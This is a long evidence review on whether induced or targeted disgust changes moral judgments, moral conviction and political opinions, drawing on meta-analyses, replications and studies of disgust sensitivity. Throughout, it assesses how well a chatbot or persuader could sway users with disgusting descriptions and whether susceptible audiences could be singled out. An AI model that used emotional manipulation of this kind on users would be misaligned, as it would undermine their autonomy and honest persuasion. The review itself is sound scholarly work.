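There is little evidence that disgusting tastes and smells affect moral judgments more than disgusting sights do. Landy and Goodwin found an average effect of 0.37 for taste and smell, compared with 0.13 for visual sources, but the 0.37 comes from only eight results. Two of them (1.01 and 1.18) belong to the original bitter-drink experiment, and the drink had almost no effect when Ghelfi and colleagues retested it. The other six have a simple average of about 0.14.

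The average of 0.00 for cleansing is harder to interpret. Schnall, Benton and Harvey expected washing to soften judgments by removing disgust. Other researchers have argued that people who feel clean also feel morally pure, and condemn wrongdoers to protect that status. If both happen, they may cancel out. Landy and Goodwin left out studies that only compared clean participants with a control group, because these manipulate how people see themselves rather than how disgusted they are.

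Salvo and colleagues also sorted studies by the target of the disgust. When the disgust had no particular target and participants judged somebody else, the average effect was −0.03 (eight studies, 1,315 participants). When it was directed at other people and participants judged other people, the average was 0.68 (12 studies, 1,273 participants). The first group of studies comes closest to testing whether leftover disgust spills over into an unrelated judgment, and its average doesn't support that claim. The second may be more relevant to persuasion, though the difference between the categories was only marginally significant once Salvo and colleagues removed outliers. Describing something as disgusting also doesn't always make people judge it more harshly. *Health Behaviors Are Moralized When Perceived to Cause Harm* reports an experiment in which people condemned going to a crowded festival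 while sick more strongly when the description made it seem harmful, but not when it made it seem disgusting.

#### Disgust and neutral acts

The moralization hypothesis, that disgust can make a neutral act seem wrong, has slightly more support than amplification in Landy and Goodwin's analysis. The average effect across thirteen results was 0.21, with a confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.37. But published results averaged 0.33 and unpublished ones 0.14, and the three largest effects came from experiments with 63 people or fewer. The largest unpublished effect (0.41) came from an experiment whose bad smell seems to have mostly failed to disgust people. So there is weak evidence of an effect, but it may reflect a general tendency to rate things more negatively.

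### When might unrelated disgust still matter?

Defenders of the amplification hypothesis argue that disgust affects only some people or some judgments, and that averages hide this. The variation between studies makes that possible. But researchers have proposed many conditions for the effect, often after finding little or no effect in the whole sample. Schnall and colleagues found it among people who attend to their bodies, while others found it among people who have poor control of their attention, have trouble telling their emotions apart, or are low in mindfulness. If disgust had no effect and researchers tested five such traits, they would have about a 23% chance of at least one false positive at the usual 5% threshold. Each proposed condition therefore needs to be tested again in a new study before it can count as support for the hypothesis.

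#### Bodily awareness

Schnall and colleagues found in three of their four main experiments that disgust had a greater effect on people who tended to notice bodily sensations such as a turning stomach. This is plausible, but Ghelfi and colleagues report that Johnson and colleagues tested it directly in their 2016 replication and found no evidence for it. Ghelfi and colleagues did not measure bodily awareness consistently enough to test it themselves.

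Repetitions of the bitter-drink experiment also tested its suggestion that disgust mainly affects political conservatives. The original had only 19 conservatives, and the repetitions had 162. Across the five samples with enough conservatives to compare, conservatives judged slightly more harshly after bitters than after water (0.21), but more mildly than after punch (−0.46). Both estimates are very uncertain.

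#### Purity violations

If disgust evolved to keep people away from contamination, it might affect judgments of sexual or food taboos more than judgments of theft. Two experiments found this pattern. In Horberg and colleagues' experiment, the toilet scene made participants harsher mainly about purity violations (an effect size of 0.37, compared with 0.15 for other wrongs). In Seidel and Prinz's experiment, the sound of someone vomiting had a large effect on purity judgments (0.92) and none on others (−0.06).

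Landy and Goodwin found no such difference across the literature, with average effects of 0.10 for purity violations and 0.11 for other wrongs. In an unpublished experiment by Piazza and colleagues, burping and vomiting sounds did not make purity judgments harsher (−0.02). Ghelfi and colleagues analyzed the stories about incest and eating a dog separately and again found no sign that bitters made people harsher than both water and punch.

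The results of the imitation-vomit experiment were more ambiguous. Olatunji and colleagues asked how wrong each act was and how much punishment it deserved. People with a hand in the vomit recommended more punishment for purity violations than for other wrongs, while people with a hand in ice water did the opposite. But the vomit group recommended barely more punishment for purity violations than people with a hand in lukewarm water (4.50 against 4.45 out of 7). The contrast arose mostly because the other ratings were lower.

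A newer experiment, *Scents of right and wrong* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), points the same way. In it, 36 Chinese undergraduates judged the same six acts on three occasions, two weeks apart, while smelling fish, strawberry or plain water. Although 28 of them said the fish smell disgusted them, it made almost no difference to judgments of harm (0.12) or purity (0.10) compared with water. They judged harm more harshly with fish than with strawberry (0.41), but part of that gap may be because strawberry made them more lenient. The evidence is modest, because the sample could reliably detect only effects of about half a standard deviation or more, and Salvo and colleagues found weaker effects in East Asian samples than in Western ones.

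Li and colleagues also tested 93 preschool children. Those aged four to five judged more harshly with the fish smell than with water, but younger and older children did not. With so many comparisons and groups of only 26 to 39 children, chance could easily produce this pattern.

*The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology* describes a continuing debate over the theory behind the purity argument, which is that disgust has a special connection to purity violations. If it does not, there is less reason to expect a bad smell to affect judgments of these violations more than judgments of other acts.

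#### Psychological distance

In 2018 van Dijke and colleagues proposed that the effect depends on psychological distance, which is how remote an act seems in time, place or social relation. For example, a theft from a friend yesterday seems closer than a theft in another country long ago. This could help explain why experiments with different stories have produced different results.

Distance from the characters cannot easily explain why the bitter-drink replication failed, because Ghelfi and colleagues used the same six stories as the original study. Participants in different countries might still have felt closer to or further from the characters, but the results varied little between the 11 samples. For a convincing test, researchers would need to vary how distant the same act seems, use a large sample, and state beforehand when disgust should have an effect.

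#### Disgust that is too obvious

Schnall and colleagues ran a pilot study in which 43 people plunged an arm into a gooey, disgusting substance, and it did not make their judgments harsher (d = −0.12). They suggested that the goo was such an obvious source of disgust that people discounted the feeling when judging other things. This explanation follows from the misattribution account, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute. Landy and Goodwin point out that the same explanation could be given for almost any experiment that caused disgust and found no effect, unless researchers specify in advance how much disgust is too much. The original bitter drink was also hard to overlook, yet it had one of the largest effects in the literature.

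The bitter-drink replication partly tests the discounting argument, because Ghelfi and colleagues asked people what they thought the study was about. People who had no idea rated wrongdoing significantly more harshly after bitters than after water (estimated averages of 72.4 and 67.9). Those who had guessed at least part of the hypothesis gave slightly milder ratings after bitters than after water. The discounting argument predicts this pattern, but disgust is unlikely to be the reason for it, because people with no idea of the hypothesis rated wrongdoing just as harshly after sweet punch (72.2).

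### Where the debate stands

Landy reviewed the field again in *What Does Disgust Have to Do With Moral Judgment?* (2025). The review describes the findings as conflicting and not yet reconciled, and offers several ways to reconcile them. It covers experiments on unrelated disgust as well as evidence on other questions, such as whether moral wrongs themselves cause disgust. *People who seem disgusting seem more immoral* says it is unclear whether the effects of unrelated disgust replicate, are unique to disgust, or can be found at all.

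*Moral Intuitions and Emotions* (2025–26) notes that the meta-analyses conflict and roughly agrees with Landy and Goodwin, but accepts that disgust sometimes influences moral intuitions. It cites Tracy, Steckler and Heltzel (2019), who gave people ginger, which reduces nausea, and found that they judged some moderately severe purity violations less harshly. Ginger would dampen a person's reaction to the act itself, so the study addresses a different question from whether a bad smell makes someone condemn a thief.

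### Unrelated disgust from reading and imagining

A chatbot would have to evoke unrelated disgust through words, and the evidence that disgust affects moral judgments is weakest for this method. Landy and Goodwin's estimate for imagined disgust is 0.04, with a confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.17. It is based on 17 results in which people read about, imagined or remembered something disgusting.

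A few of these experiments found large effects, including one by Van Dillen and colleagues with 74 people (0.97), but the larger experiments did not. The closest to a chatbot's methods are three unpublished experiments by Baron, Royzman and Goodwin, the last of whom also co-wrote the meta-analysis. One, with 297 participants, used an illustrated article about the different consistencies of human faeces. Another, with 323, used instructions to vividly imagine swallowing a food or medicine that the participant found disgusting. The third, with 375, used short descriptions of disgusting experiences with photographs. Pre-tests or manipulation checks indicated that the material in all three was disgusting.

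The effects on moral judgment were −0.15, −0.18 and 0.03. Weighted by the number of participants, they average about −0.09, which is slightly toward more lenient judgments. The misattribution account gives a reason to expect no increase in harshness, since someone who has just read a revolting passage knows why they feel sick. A model that slipped a revolting anecdote into a conversation about an unrelated policy would therefore be unlikely to make the user judge that policy more harshly.

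## Disgust aimed at the person or policy being judged

Campaigners against a slaughterhouse describe what happens inside it, and some opponents of abortion display photographs of aborted fetuses. Integral disgust, which is disgust at the thing being judged, seems to affect judgments more than a bad smell in the room does. Salvo and colleagues found an average effect of 0.68 for disgust directed at other people. But very few experiments have varied the disgust while keeping the facts the same.

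### What a disgusting description tells the reader

A campaign to close a slaughterhouse might publish this account: "The drain had backed up, so the men stood ankle-deep in a brown soup of blood and dung, and the carcasses trailed through it on their way to the saw." As with the chatbot's description of contaminated beef, the facts alone are a reason to object, because the meat could make people ill and the managers kept the line running when they should have stopped it.

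A matched comparison needs a dry version with the same facts: "A blocked drain had flooded the floor with blood and faeces to a depth of ten centimetres. Staff continued to work, and carcasses touched the liquid before cutting." As an invented example, suppose support for closure averages 40 out of 100 among people who read neither version, 52 among those who read the dry one and 55 among those who read the vivid one. The facts would then account for 12 points of the 15-point increase, and disgust for at most 3.

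Even those 3 points could come from vividness, since "brown soup" may suggest a worse flood than "liquid". A thorough experiment would add a third version that is just as vivid and damning but not disgusting, such as one about workers collapsing from heat behind locked fire doors. If that version moved readers as much, disgust would not be needed to explain the shift.

Clifford and Jerit (2018), in *Disgust, Anxiety, and Political Learning in the Face of Threat*, came close to this kind of comparison. They gave 1,000 American adults a news story about an invented virus, and changed less than a tenth of the text between versions. Some people read that the virus caused severe headaches and debilitating joint pain, and others that it caused bloody diarrhoea and pus-filled boils. The second group felt more disgusted (by 0.28 standard deviations) but not reliably more anxious, which suggests that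 they did not find the virus much more threatening. In a second experiment, 748 students read the same article about dengue fever, and some also saw three photographs of symptoms it described. The photographs raised disgust by 0.48 standard deviations, again without a reliable change in anxiety or anger.

Neither experiment measured moral judgments or support for a policy. Clifford and Jerit tested what people learned, and their results complicate the idea of a matched comparison. Of the students who saw the photographs, 90% remembered that dengue can cause bleeding, compared with 54% of the others. But fewer remembered fever (75% against 87%) or headaches (53% against 68%). A map of the affected regions didn't change what people remembered, so the presence of a picture alone doesn't explain the difference.

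The students had read identical text but remembered different facts. Similarly, a reader of the slaughterhouse story might remember the brown soup and forget that the owners have since repaired the drain. Disgust would then have changed the reader's opinion by changing what they remembered, not by making the slaughterhouse feel wrong. Researchers would need to test readers' memory to distinguish between these two effects.

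The photographs also made students less likely to sign up for information about a campus session on dengue (14% compared with 20%). In the first experiment, describing disgusting symptoms reduced requests for more information by 10 percentage points when the story also said the virus was likely to spread. People who avoid a subject are less likely to discover that a disgusting claim about it is false.

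### People with disgusting habits

A persuader can also make a person seem disgusting, as when a prosecutor describes a defendant's habits. *People who seem disgusting seem more immoral* reports four experiments on whether this affects moral judgments. In the first, 275 people read about John, who snacks in front of the television on either chips or dead skin from his feet. John then either shoplifts or masturbates in a shop's toilet cubicle. Participants rated John's character as more immoral when he ate skin (4.59 against 3.72 out of 7, d = 0.51). But they did not rate his offence as significantly worse or think he deserved more punishment.

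Eating one's own skin is strange as well as disgusting, so the second experiment, with 238 students, compared a man who was disgusting with one who was only strange. The first enjoyed the smell of faeces, and the second obsessively collected and discarded mundane things. When each man was said to have urinated on a school fence near children, participants rated the first man's character as more immoral than the second's (d = 0.35). When each was said to have bought dinner for a penniless stranger, they rated the first man's character as less moral (d = 0.43). Strangeness therefore does not explain the whole effect.

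In the third experiment, 302 participants judged an eight-year-old who had misbehaved at school. They rated him less kind, obedient and intelligent if he ate his own snot than if he loved vegetables and disliked sweets (d = 0.58), but gave him the same time-out, about 5.7 minutes. A child who prefers vegetables to sweets may seem unusually well behaved, which could explain part of the difference in ratings.

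In the fourth experiment, John had done nothing wrong, but the 290 participants still thought the skin-eater was more immoral (d = 0.52) and more likely to do wrong in future (d = 0.55). This was the only experiment in which the wrongs themselves clearly seemed worse when he committed them (d = 0.32). The researchers suggest that results were weak in the other experiments because people expect bad behaviour from someone they find disgusting, so it shocks them less, and this may offset their lower opinion of his character.

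These participants may not have been acting on a feeling. In the second experiment, they reported about as much disgust whichever man had committed the offence, although they gave these ratings only after reading both stories. In the fourth, the difference in character ratings remained after the researchers statistically controlled for how disgusted people felt. Participants may instead have inferred that a man who eats his own skin ignores other rules too. Chapman (2018) similarly suggests that doing something disgusting may be an especially strong signal about a person.

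*Beyond Purity* also connects disgust with character. Participants felt more disgust at animal cruelty, which suggests bad character, and more anger at domestic abuse, which people see as the worse act. If this holds in politics, a chatbot that made a minister seem disgusting might damage the minister's reputation without making anyone think worse of their decisions.

### Photographs of abortion

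Other researchers have studied moral conviction, which is how far people see their attitude as a matter of right and wrong. For example, two people may both oppose eating meat, one because meat production seems immoral and the other because meat tastes bad, but only the first has a moral conviction (Luttrell and Togans, 2021). People on opposite sides of an issue can have equally strong moral convictions, as supporters and opponents of abortion can. A message that increases moral conviction may therefore not change anyone's position, but it can still matter because, as Luttrell and Togans note, people with more moral conviction keep a greater distance from those who disagree and are less willing to compromise.

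*Moralization Through Moral Shock* (Wisneski and Skitka, 2017) tested whether disgusting pictures increase moral conviction about abortion. Participants thought they were doing a recognition task, in which pictures and words flashed on a screen. Depending on the group, the pictures showed aborted fetuses, animal abuse, other disgusting things such as overflowing toilets, or everyday objects. The pictures appeared for either 14 milliseconds, too briefly for people to know what they had seen, or 250 milliseconds. Participants then answered questions about abortion in what they believed was a separate study.

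Only people who had consciously seen the pictures of fetuses showed higher moral conviction than the group shown everyday objects. Gore alone was not enough, since the pictures of animal abuse were also bloody. Disgust without awareness was not enough either, although *Attitude Moralization* (Skitka, Wisneski and Brandt, 2018) reports a pilot test in which disgusting pictures shown for 14 milliseconds led people to see more disgust in abstract paintings. Knowing the source of unrelated disgust should weaken its effect, but here the effect appeared only when people could see the source. This is favourable for a persuader, because readers of a disgusting passage know what it is about.

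A second study repeated the result and added a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. Disgust accounted for the rise in moral conviction, while anger and beliefs about harm did not. However, Wisneski and Skitka did not randomly assign people to feel more or less disgusted by the same picture. People who found the fetuses more disgusting may have differed in other ways, such as how wrong they already thought abortion was. The experiments also had no group that saw abortion-related pictures that weren't disgusting, such as a clinic waiting room or an ultrasound scan. This makes it hard to separate the effect of disgust from the effect of being reminded what an abortion involves.

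Skitka and colleagues also describe a survey of American voters in September 2012 and again in the week before that year's presidential election. People who felt more hostile toward the candidate they opposed became more morally convinced about that candidate, while beliefs about the harm either candidate would do did not predict any change. The finding fits the laboratory results, but the measure of hostility combined anger with disgust. Skitka and colleagues warn that three studies cannot show how moralization works for everyone.

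A later experiment did not support their conclusion. Wisneski, Hanson and Morgan (2020), in *The roles of disgust and harm perception in political attitude moralization*, preregistered their main analyses, used a sample large enough for high statistical power, and tracked changes in each person's moral conviction. They tried to make some participants disgusted and others angry. They succeeded only with anger, and neither attempt changed moral conviction. In exploratory analyses, the moral conviction of people who perceived more harm grew over time, while disgust, anger and sadness made no difference.

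This is better evidence about anger than about disgust, because the attempt to disgust people failed. The finding about harm is exploratory and correlational, but it is the opposite of what the 2017 experiments and the election survey found. Wisneski worked on all of these studies, so differences between rival laboratories probably don't explain the conflict. The evidence that disgust increases moral conviction about abortion comes from two experiments that used one unusually shocking set of photographs.

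### Disgust in political messages

*How Emotional Frames Moralize and Polarize Political Attitudes* reports three experiments on food policy debates, using persuasive messages that tend to make people angry or disgusted. The messages led people to see the issues in more moral terms, which in turn made opinion more polarized. The effect of reading one message lasted at least two weeks. Both disgust and anger helped explain why people moralized the issue, but only anger seemed to explain the polarization.

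But a persuasive message also contains an argument, which can moralize an issue without disgusting anyone. *Moral Frames Are Persuasive and Moralize Attitudes* (Kodapanakkal, 2022) describes earlier work that changed conservatives' opinions on same-sex marriage by calling same-sex couples "proud and patriotic Americans". A disgusting message about food additives may likewise persuade mainly because it says that a company is knowingly poisoning children.

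Disgust can also turn people against the speaker. *The Gag Reflex*, which combines a 1993 national survey with two original studies, concludes that disgust is a "powerful but contingent" way to change opinions on gay rights, because some people become indignant at whoever uses it. Those who felt disgusted usually also felt angry (the correlation was 0.67), yet the two feelings pushed opinion in opposite directions. A test of a written appeal could therefore find an average effect close to zero if the appeal disgusts half its readers into agreement and angers the other half into opposition.

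In one of these studies, some participants described something about gays and lesbians that had made them feel disgusted, while others described whatever came to mind. Because participants chose what to describe, the two groups probably thought about different facts as well as feeling different emotions. The instructions also listed statements in the media and the way ordinary people talk about gays and lesbians as examples of disgusting things, so someone who supported gay rights could have written about prejudice that disgusted them.

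In *The Limits of Appealing to Disgust* (2018), the philosopher Joshua May argues that disgust is usually an effect of moral judgment and at best slightly strengthens a belief that someone already holds. If so, repulsive photographs of abortion convince few people but may rally those who are already opposed. The experiments with such photographs are compatible with this, since they found stronger moral conviction but did not find that many people changed their position.

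### Videos about eating meat

In *Understanding the Process of Moralization*, Feinberg, Kovacheff and colleagues (2019) followed people over weeks as they learned about the suffering of farm animals. The first of their three studies tracked students through a semester of a psychology course in which the lecturer often discussed animal welfare. In the second, 239 American meat-eaters watched videos of animal suffering in three sessions over about a month and answered questions before, between and after the sessions. The third repeated this with 350 frequent meat-eaters who had said at the start that eating meat was not at all immoral.

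People's emotions about eating meat predicted how much they moralized it several days or weeks later. The other strong predictor was what Feinberg and colleagues call moral piggybacking, which means connecting the issue to a principle one already holds, such as that killing is wrong. Feinberg and colleagues had planned to analyse guilt, shame, disgust, anger, outrage and sadness separately, but averaged them because people who felt one strongly tended to feel them all. The studies therefore link feeling bad about meat to moralizing it, but cannot show whether disgust plays a separate role.

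The third study also suggests that facts may change moral views by evoking emotion. People who came to believe that animals suffer more also moralized meat more, but this link disappeared once the researchers accounted for emotion and moral piggybacking. One would expect this if the facts about suffering made people feel guilty or disgusted, and those feelings then changed their moral views. If so, a researcher who removed the facts would also remove much of the emotion.

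Most viewers of the videos did not moralize meat. Feinberg and colleagues grouped the 239 people in the second study by how their answers changed. One group of 57 moralized meat steadily more, by an average of 0.41 points between questionnaires. Another 46 people hardly changed, and the remaining 136 moralized it very slightly less, by 0.05 points each time. Weighted by group size, the average rise was about 0.08 points between questionnaires, or roughly a quarter of a point over the month. None of the three studies had a comparison group that did not see the material, so repeated questioning may have caused part of even this modest rise. Many people also dropped out, and those who found the videos unbearable may have been the first to leave.

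Disgust at meat can also follow from a moral view. Rozin (1997) found that people who were vegetarian for moral reasons thought meat was more disgusting than people who avoided it for their health did, and interpreted this as a consequence of moralization. The comparison doesn't show whether the disgust or the moral view came first, but it is a reason to be cautious about any study that measures both at the same time.

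### Harm as a rival explanation

Kurt Gray and other defenders of a harm-based account think that people condemn disgusting acts because the acts seem harmful. Schein, Ritter and Gray, in *Harm Mediates the Disgust-Immorality Link*, tested this in three studies on topics including gay marriage, sexual acts and blasphemy. People who were more disgusted by an act condemned it more. But this link shrank when the researchers accounted for how harmful people thought the act was, and in many cases it vanished.

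Defenders of disgust often cite stories about acts that seem to harm nobody, such as a brother and sister sleeping together once. Chapman, citing work by Royzman and by Gray, points out that people may perceive harm in such stories even when the writer has tried to remove it. For instance, a reader may not believe that the siblings' relationship will be unaffected. If so, these stories do not show that people condemn harmless acts out of disgust.

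However, perceived harm has the same weakness as disgust in a mediation analysis, because it too can result from moral judgment. Schein and Gray accept in *The Theory of Dyadic Morality* that when people think an act is wrong, it also starts to look harmful to them, and that the two beliefs can then reinforce each other. If disgust makes someone condemn an act, and condemning it makes the act seem harmful, controlling for perceived harm would wrongly remove part of the effect of disgust.

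Randomly varying both the harm and the disgust in a description avoids this problem. The experiment mentioned earlier about going to a festival while sick did this, and only harm made people condemn the behaviour more. That supports the harm-based account, at least for spreading illness, which is obviously dangerous to others.

Purity violations are the best case for the other side. Chapman describes the view that, for some people, doing something disgusting is wrong in itself, perhaps because it defiles the soul. Rottman and Young (2019) found that people judged violence and maltreatment more harshly as the amount or severity increased, but that these factors mattered much less for sacrilege and deviant sexual acts. If people condemned these acts only for the harm they cause, more of the act should mean more harm and a harsher judgment. So something besides harm seems to affect judgments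 of purity, but it need not be disgust. A rule that certain things are never permissible would produce the same pattern.

Piazza (2017) notes that it is also unclear whether people who call an immoral act disgusting feel the same emotion as they do at filth. Gray, MacCormack and colleagues (2022) distinguish people's bodily arousal from their judgment that an act is disgusting. If only the judgment predicts condemnation, a persuader would gain little by making readers queasy.

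### What changed, and for how long

The studies measured different outcomes, and few of them followed people for long.

| Study | Target of the disgust | What changed | Last measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *People who seem disgusting seem more immoral* | A person | Judgments of character (d = 0.35 to 0.58) | Same session |
| Wisneski and Skitka | Abortion | Moral conviction | Same session |
| *How Emotional Frames Moralize and Polarize Political Attitudes* | Food policy | Moralization and polarization | At least two weeks after one message |
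| Feinberg and colleagues | Eating meat | Moralization | About a month or a semester, with repeated exposure |
| Clifford and Jerit | A disease | Memory and requests for information | Same session |

When disgust was aimed at a person, judgments of their character shifted by about half a standard deviation in several experiments, more than judgments of what they had done. Studies of policies mostly measured moral intensity, which is a poor predictor of how many people would change sides. Among the effects of a single message, those on food policy lasted longest, but nobody has shown that disgust itself, apart from the argument, made them last.

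Disgust made Clifford and Jerit's students less likely to sign up for information, which was the clearest measure of behaviour. Feinberg and colleagues asked people about their intentions but did not check what they went on to eat. In their second study, people who had moralized meat rated their likelihood of becoming vegetarian at 2.74 out of 5, compared with 1.33 for those who had come to moralize it less. They were also more willing to limit how much meat they ate (3.91 against 2.26).

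## Are some people easier to move with disgust?

Most people who watched Feinberg and colleagues' videos of animal suffering did not come to see eating meat as a moral issue. A persuader who could identify the exceptions in advance might show disgusting material only to them and argue more calmly with everyone else. There is little evidence that disgusting messages are more persuasive to people who are easily disgusted, although such people are the obvious candidates and judge many acts more harshly than others do.

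### What disgust sensitivity predicts

Researchers usually measure disgust sensitivity by asking about everyday situations. *Conservatives are more easily disgusted than liberals* (Inbar, Pizarro and Bloom, 2008) used a short questionnaire that asks American adults whether they avoid touching the seat in a public toilet, and how disgusting it would be to drink from a stranger's can of soda by mistake. Scores on the full version are stable over time and predict whether people will actually do disgusting things, so they reflect more than a passing mood.

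Donner and colleagues found a correlation of 0.23 between disgust sensitivity and moral condemnation, using data from 72,443 people. That is equivalent to a d of about 0.47, more than four times Landy and Goodwin's estimate for induced disgust. The correlation was stronger for disgust at sexual acts than at sources of infection, and stronger for judgments of purity than for other moral judgments. It was strongest between sexual disgust and purity judgments.

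Even so, a correlation of 0.23 is too weak to predict an individual's moral judgments well. Suppose a persuader picks the most disgust-sensitive tenth of the population. If scores are normally distributed, these people would condemn wrongdoing about 0.4 standard deviations more than average, but about a third of them would still be more lenient than the typical person.

### Other explanations for the correlation

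Moral views can cause disgust as well as result from it. *Disgust sensitivity and meat consumption* (Fessler, 2003) reports a survey of 945 adults in which more disgust-sensitive people ate more meat, the opposite of what we would expect if disgust turned people into moral vegetarians. People who avoided meat for moral reasons were no more disgust-sensitive than those who avoided it for other reasons. Faunalytics' summary of the survey, *Disgust Sensitivity And Meat Consumption*, concludes that moral vegetarians find meat disgusting because of their moral beliefs. An anti-meat campaigner who targeted easily disgusted people would therefore reach people who eat more meat than average and whose disgust has not put them off it so far.

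Political ideology could also influence both disgust sensitivity and moral condemnation. A conservative upbringing might teach someone to be fastidious about the body and, separately, to condemn certain sexual acts. The two would then correlate even if neither affected the other. Personality could also produce this correlation. Inbar and colleagues note that disgust-sensitive people tend to fear death more and seek excitement less, and that both traits are related to conservatism. They found some evidence against fear of death as the explanation, because people's answers to questions about corpses and gore did not reliably predict how conservative they were.

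The third problem is that questionnaires on disgust and on morality sometimes measure nearly the same thing. One item on the full disgust scale describes a man of 30 who pursues sex with women half a century older than he is. Someone who thinks this is wrong may call it disgusting for that reason. Some moral surveys also include a question about whether "someone did something disgusting" matters to right and wrong. The overlap is probably greatest between sexual disgust and purity judgments, where Donner and colleagues found the strongest correlation.

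### Harsh about wrongdoing, or about everything?

Disgust-sensitive people may simply make more extreme judgments of all kinds. Landy and Piazza tested this idea in four studies in *Re-evaluating Moral Disgust*. In the first, 202 Americans rated how wrong it was for people at a high school to do things that were immoral (such as pushing someone to the ground), against school rules (such as not wearing a uniform), or merely imprudent (such as eating junk food). Participants also read seven descriptions of unpleasant things, such as mould on leftovers, and rated how strongly each would make them feel various emotions.

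The table gives the correlation between each emotion and ratings of wrongness.

| Tendency to feel | Moral wrongs | Broken rules | Imprudent acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disgusted | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Irritated | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Angry | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| Afraid | −0.07 | 0.28 | 0.32 |

Disgust sensitivity predicted disapproval of junk food as well as it predicted disapproval of violence. For moral wrongs, disgust stood out from anger and fear, which made almost no difference. But participants rated every emotion in response to the same disgusting things, which is a questionable way to measure how easily someone gets angry or frightened.

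Landy and Piazza fixed this in their fourth study by choosing separate photographs to evoke each emotion. The 251 participants also judged photographs of six immoral acts, such as a carjacking. This time disgust did not stand out. Disgust and anger each had a correlation of 0.35 with wrongness ratings, compared with 0.34 for fear and 0.43 for sadness.

The other two studies were about non-moral judgments. In one study of 200 people, those who were more easily disgusted thought students who had done something foolish were less competent (a correlation of −0.21). In the other, 300 people rated faces and paintings. The more disgust-sensitive people gave lower ratings to faces, which people generally disliked, and slightly higher ratings to landscapes and abstract art, which people generally liked. The results for landscapes and abstract art were not statistically significant on their own, so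 there is only weak evidence that disgust-sensitive people make more extreme judgments, and not just more negative ones.

Landy and Piazza think that people use their feelings as information, so those who feel more strongly judge more strongly. Another possibility is that some people tend to choose the ends of rating scales whatever the question. On either account, a disgust questionnaire doesn't identify people who are susceptible to disgust in particular. If Landy and Piazza are right, people who score high on it might respond just as well to a sad or frightening message.

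### Disgust and conservatism

Campaigns rarely have people's answers to a disgust questionnaire, but they often know how those people vote. Inbar and colleagues found that more disgust-sensitive people described themselves as more conservative, both among 181 American adults (a standardized coefficient of 0.22, which can be read much like a correlation) and among 84 students (0.27). But the adults' party membership was a poor guide to their disgust sensitivity. Republicans averaged 2.66 on the four-point disgust scale and Democrats 2.56, and the differences between party groups were not statistically significant.

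The students also gave their views on ten political issues. Those who were more easily disgusted were more opposed to abortion (0.36) and gay marriage (0.35), as Inbar and colleagues had predicted. They were also more supportive of tax cuts (0.39), which nobody had predicted and later studies did not confirm. An unexpected coefficient that large, in a sample of only 84 students, is a reason to treat the others cautiously too.

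To check whether the sexual items on the questionnaire had produced these results, Inbar and colleagues repeated the analysis with only eight questions about basic triggers such as cockroaches and vomit. The coefficient for gay marriage fell to 0.24, while the one for abortion rose slightly to 0.39. So the sexual items may explain part of the link with gay marriage, but they do not explain the link with abortion.

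Later work found that whether disgust goes with left-wing or right-wing views depends on which disgusting things people are asked about. Elad-Strenger and colleagues, in *Is Disgust a “Conservative” Emotion?* (2020), varied the list across five studies. According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, they began with German students and included situations meant to disgust the left, such as tax evasion and racism, and others meant to disgust the right, such as homosexuality. On a scale that asked only how easily people felt disgust, without naming triggers, political orientation made no difference.

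Part of this result may come from people using "disgusting" to mean "bad". But that looser use is as much a problem with answers about homosexuality as with answers about tax evasion, and older questionnaires counted such answers as evidence that conservatives are squeamish. Conservatives may still be somewhat more disgusted by germs and vermin, as the eight basic questions suggest. That would not make them easier to disgust in general, so a persuader would have to choose the subject to suit the audience.

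### The search for a bodily difference

Some researchers claimed that the left and right differ in their physical reactions as well as their answers to questionnaires. In 2008 Oxley and colleagues showed 46 people in Nebraska a series of images, three of them threatening, and measured how much sweating raised their skin conductance. People who reacted more strongly to the threats held more socially conservative views. In 2011 the same team reported a similar result for disgusting images in a study of 50 people. If this were right, conservatives' greater sensitivity to such images wouldn't depend on how they describe themselves.

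Bakker, Schumacher and colleagues tried to reproduce the 2008 result in *Conservatives and liberals have similar physiological responses to threats* (2020). They had noticed in their own laboratories that reactions to threatening pictures did not correlate with political views, so they obtained the original images and preregistered a close replication. They found no link between skin conductance and conservatism among 202 participants recruited in Philadelphia. Looser replications with 352 people in the United States and 81 in the Netherlands didn't find one either. They also found no support for the claim about disgust.

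Sample size helps explain the conflict. With 46 people, only a correlation of about 0.29 or more is statistically significant, whereas 202 people give about an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.20. Bakker and colleagues also found that people who reacted strongly to one image did not reliably react strongly to the others, so there may not be a stable bodily sensitivity that could explain people's politics.

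Studies disagree on whether people who report stronger reactions to threatening images are more socially conservative. The Psychologist describes a replication in Denmark and the United States that found this link, even though people's bodily responses showed no such pattern. *Being of one mind* (Arceneaux, Bakker and Schumacher, 2026) tested the link with 1,094 Americans and 1,249 Dutch people in a registered report, in which a journal accepts the plan of a study before the researchers collect the data. Participants rated how aroused they felt on seeing a snake, a spider, a gun and an attack. The ratings were unrelated to social conservatism in both countries. The American data were about 20 times more likely if there was no link than if there was one, and the Dutch data were about 14 times more likely.

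Arceneaux and colleagues conclude that the link between conservatism and sensitivity to negative things is "essentially, not replicable". But their large study used threatening pictures rather than disgusting ones, so it does not overturn the findings from disgust questionnaires. They also suggest that conservatives may describe themselves as alert to danger because they value alertness, a possibility that applies to both kinds of self-report.

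*Fight, Flight, or Vote Right?* (Dong, Lucifora and colleagues, 2025) is more sympathetic to the original idea. It reviewed 19 studies of conservatism and threat, excluding those that looked only at disgust, and found that 11 supported a link, though it describes the link as modest. Such a count gives a study of 46 people the same weight as a study of 1,000 and doesn't correct for publication bias, so the larger preregistered studies are a better guide.

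### Different views or a stronger response?

Everything so far concerns whether easily disgusted people hold different views. A persuader needs to know whether disgusting messages change their views more than other people's. Suppose that after reading the dry text about the plan to halve meat inspections, easily disgusted readers rate their support at 40 out of 100 and other readers rate theirs at 50. If the vivid text lowers both ratings by 5 points, the easily disgusted readers still like the plan less, but they are no easier to move. They are easier to move only if the vivid text lowers their support more, say by 15 points against 5 for other readers. Statisticians call this difference in effect an interaction.

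Easily disgusted people can judge behaviour more harshly without being easier to move with disgust. In *Age and moral disgust*, for example, disgust-sensitive people judged the behaviour in short stories more harshly than others did, by the same amount whatever the character's age. This shows that a trait can predict harsh judgment without changing how people respond to what an experiment varies, but this experiment varied age, not disgust. Easily disgusted people could even be harder to turn against a plan, because many of them may oppose it already.

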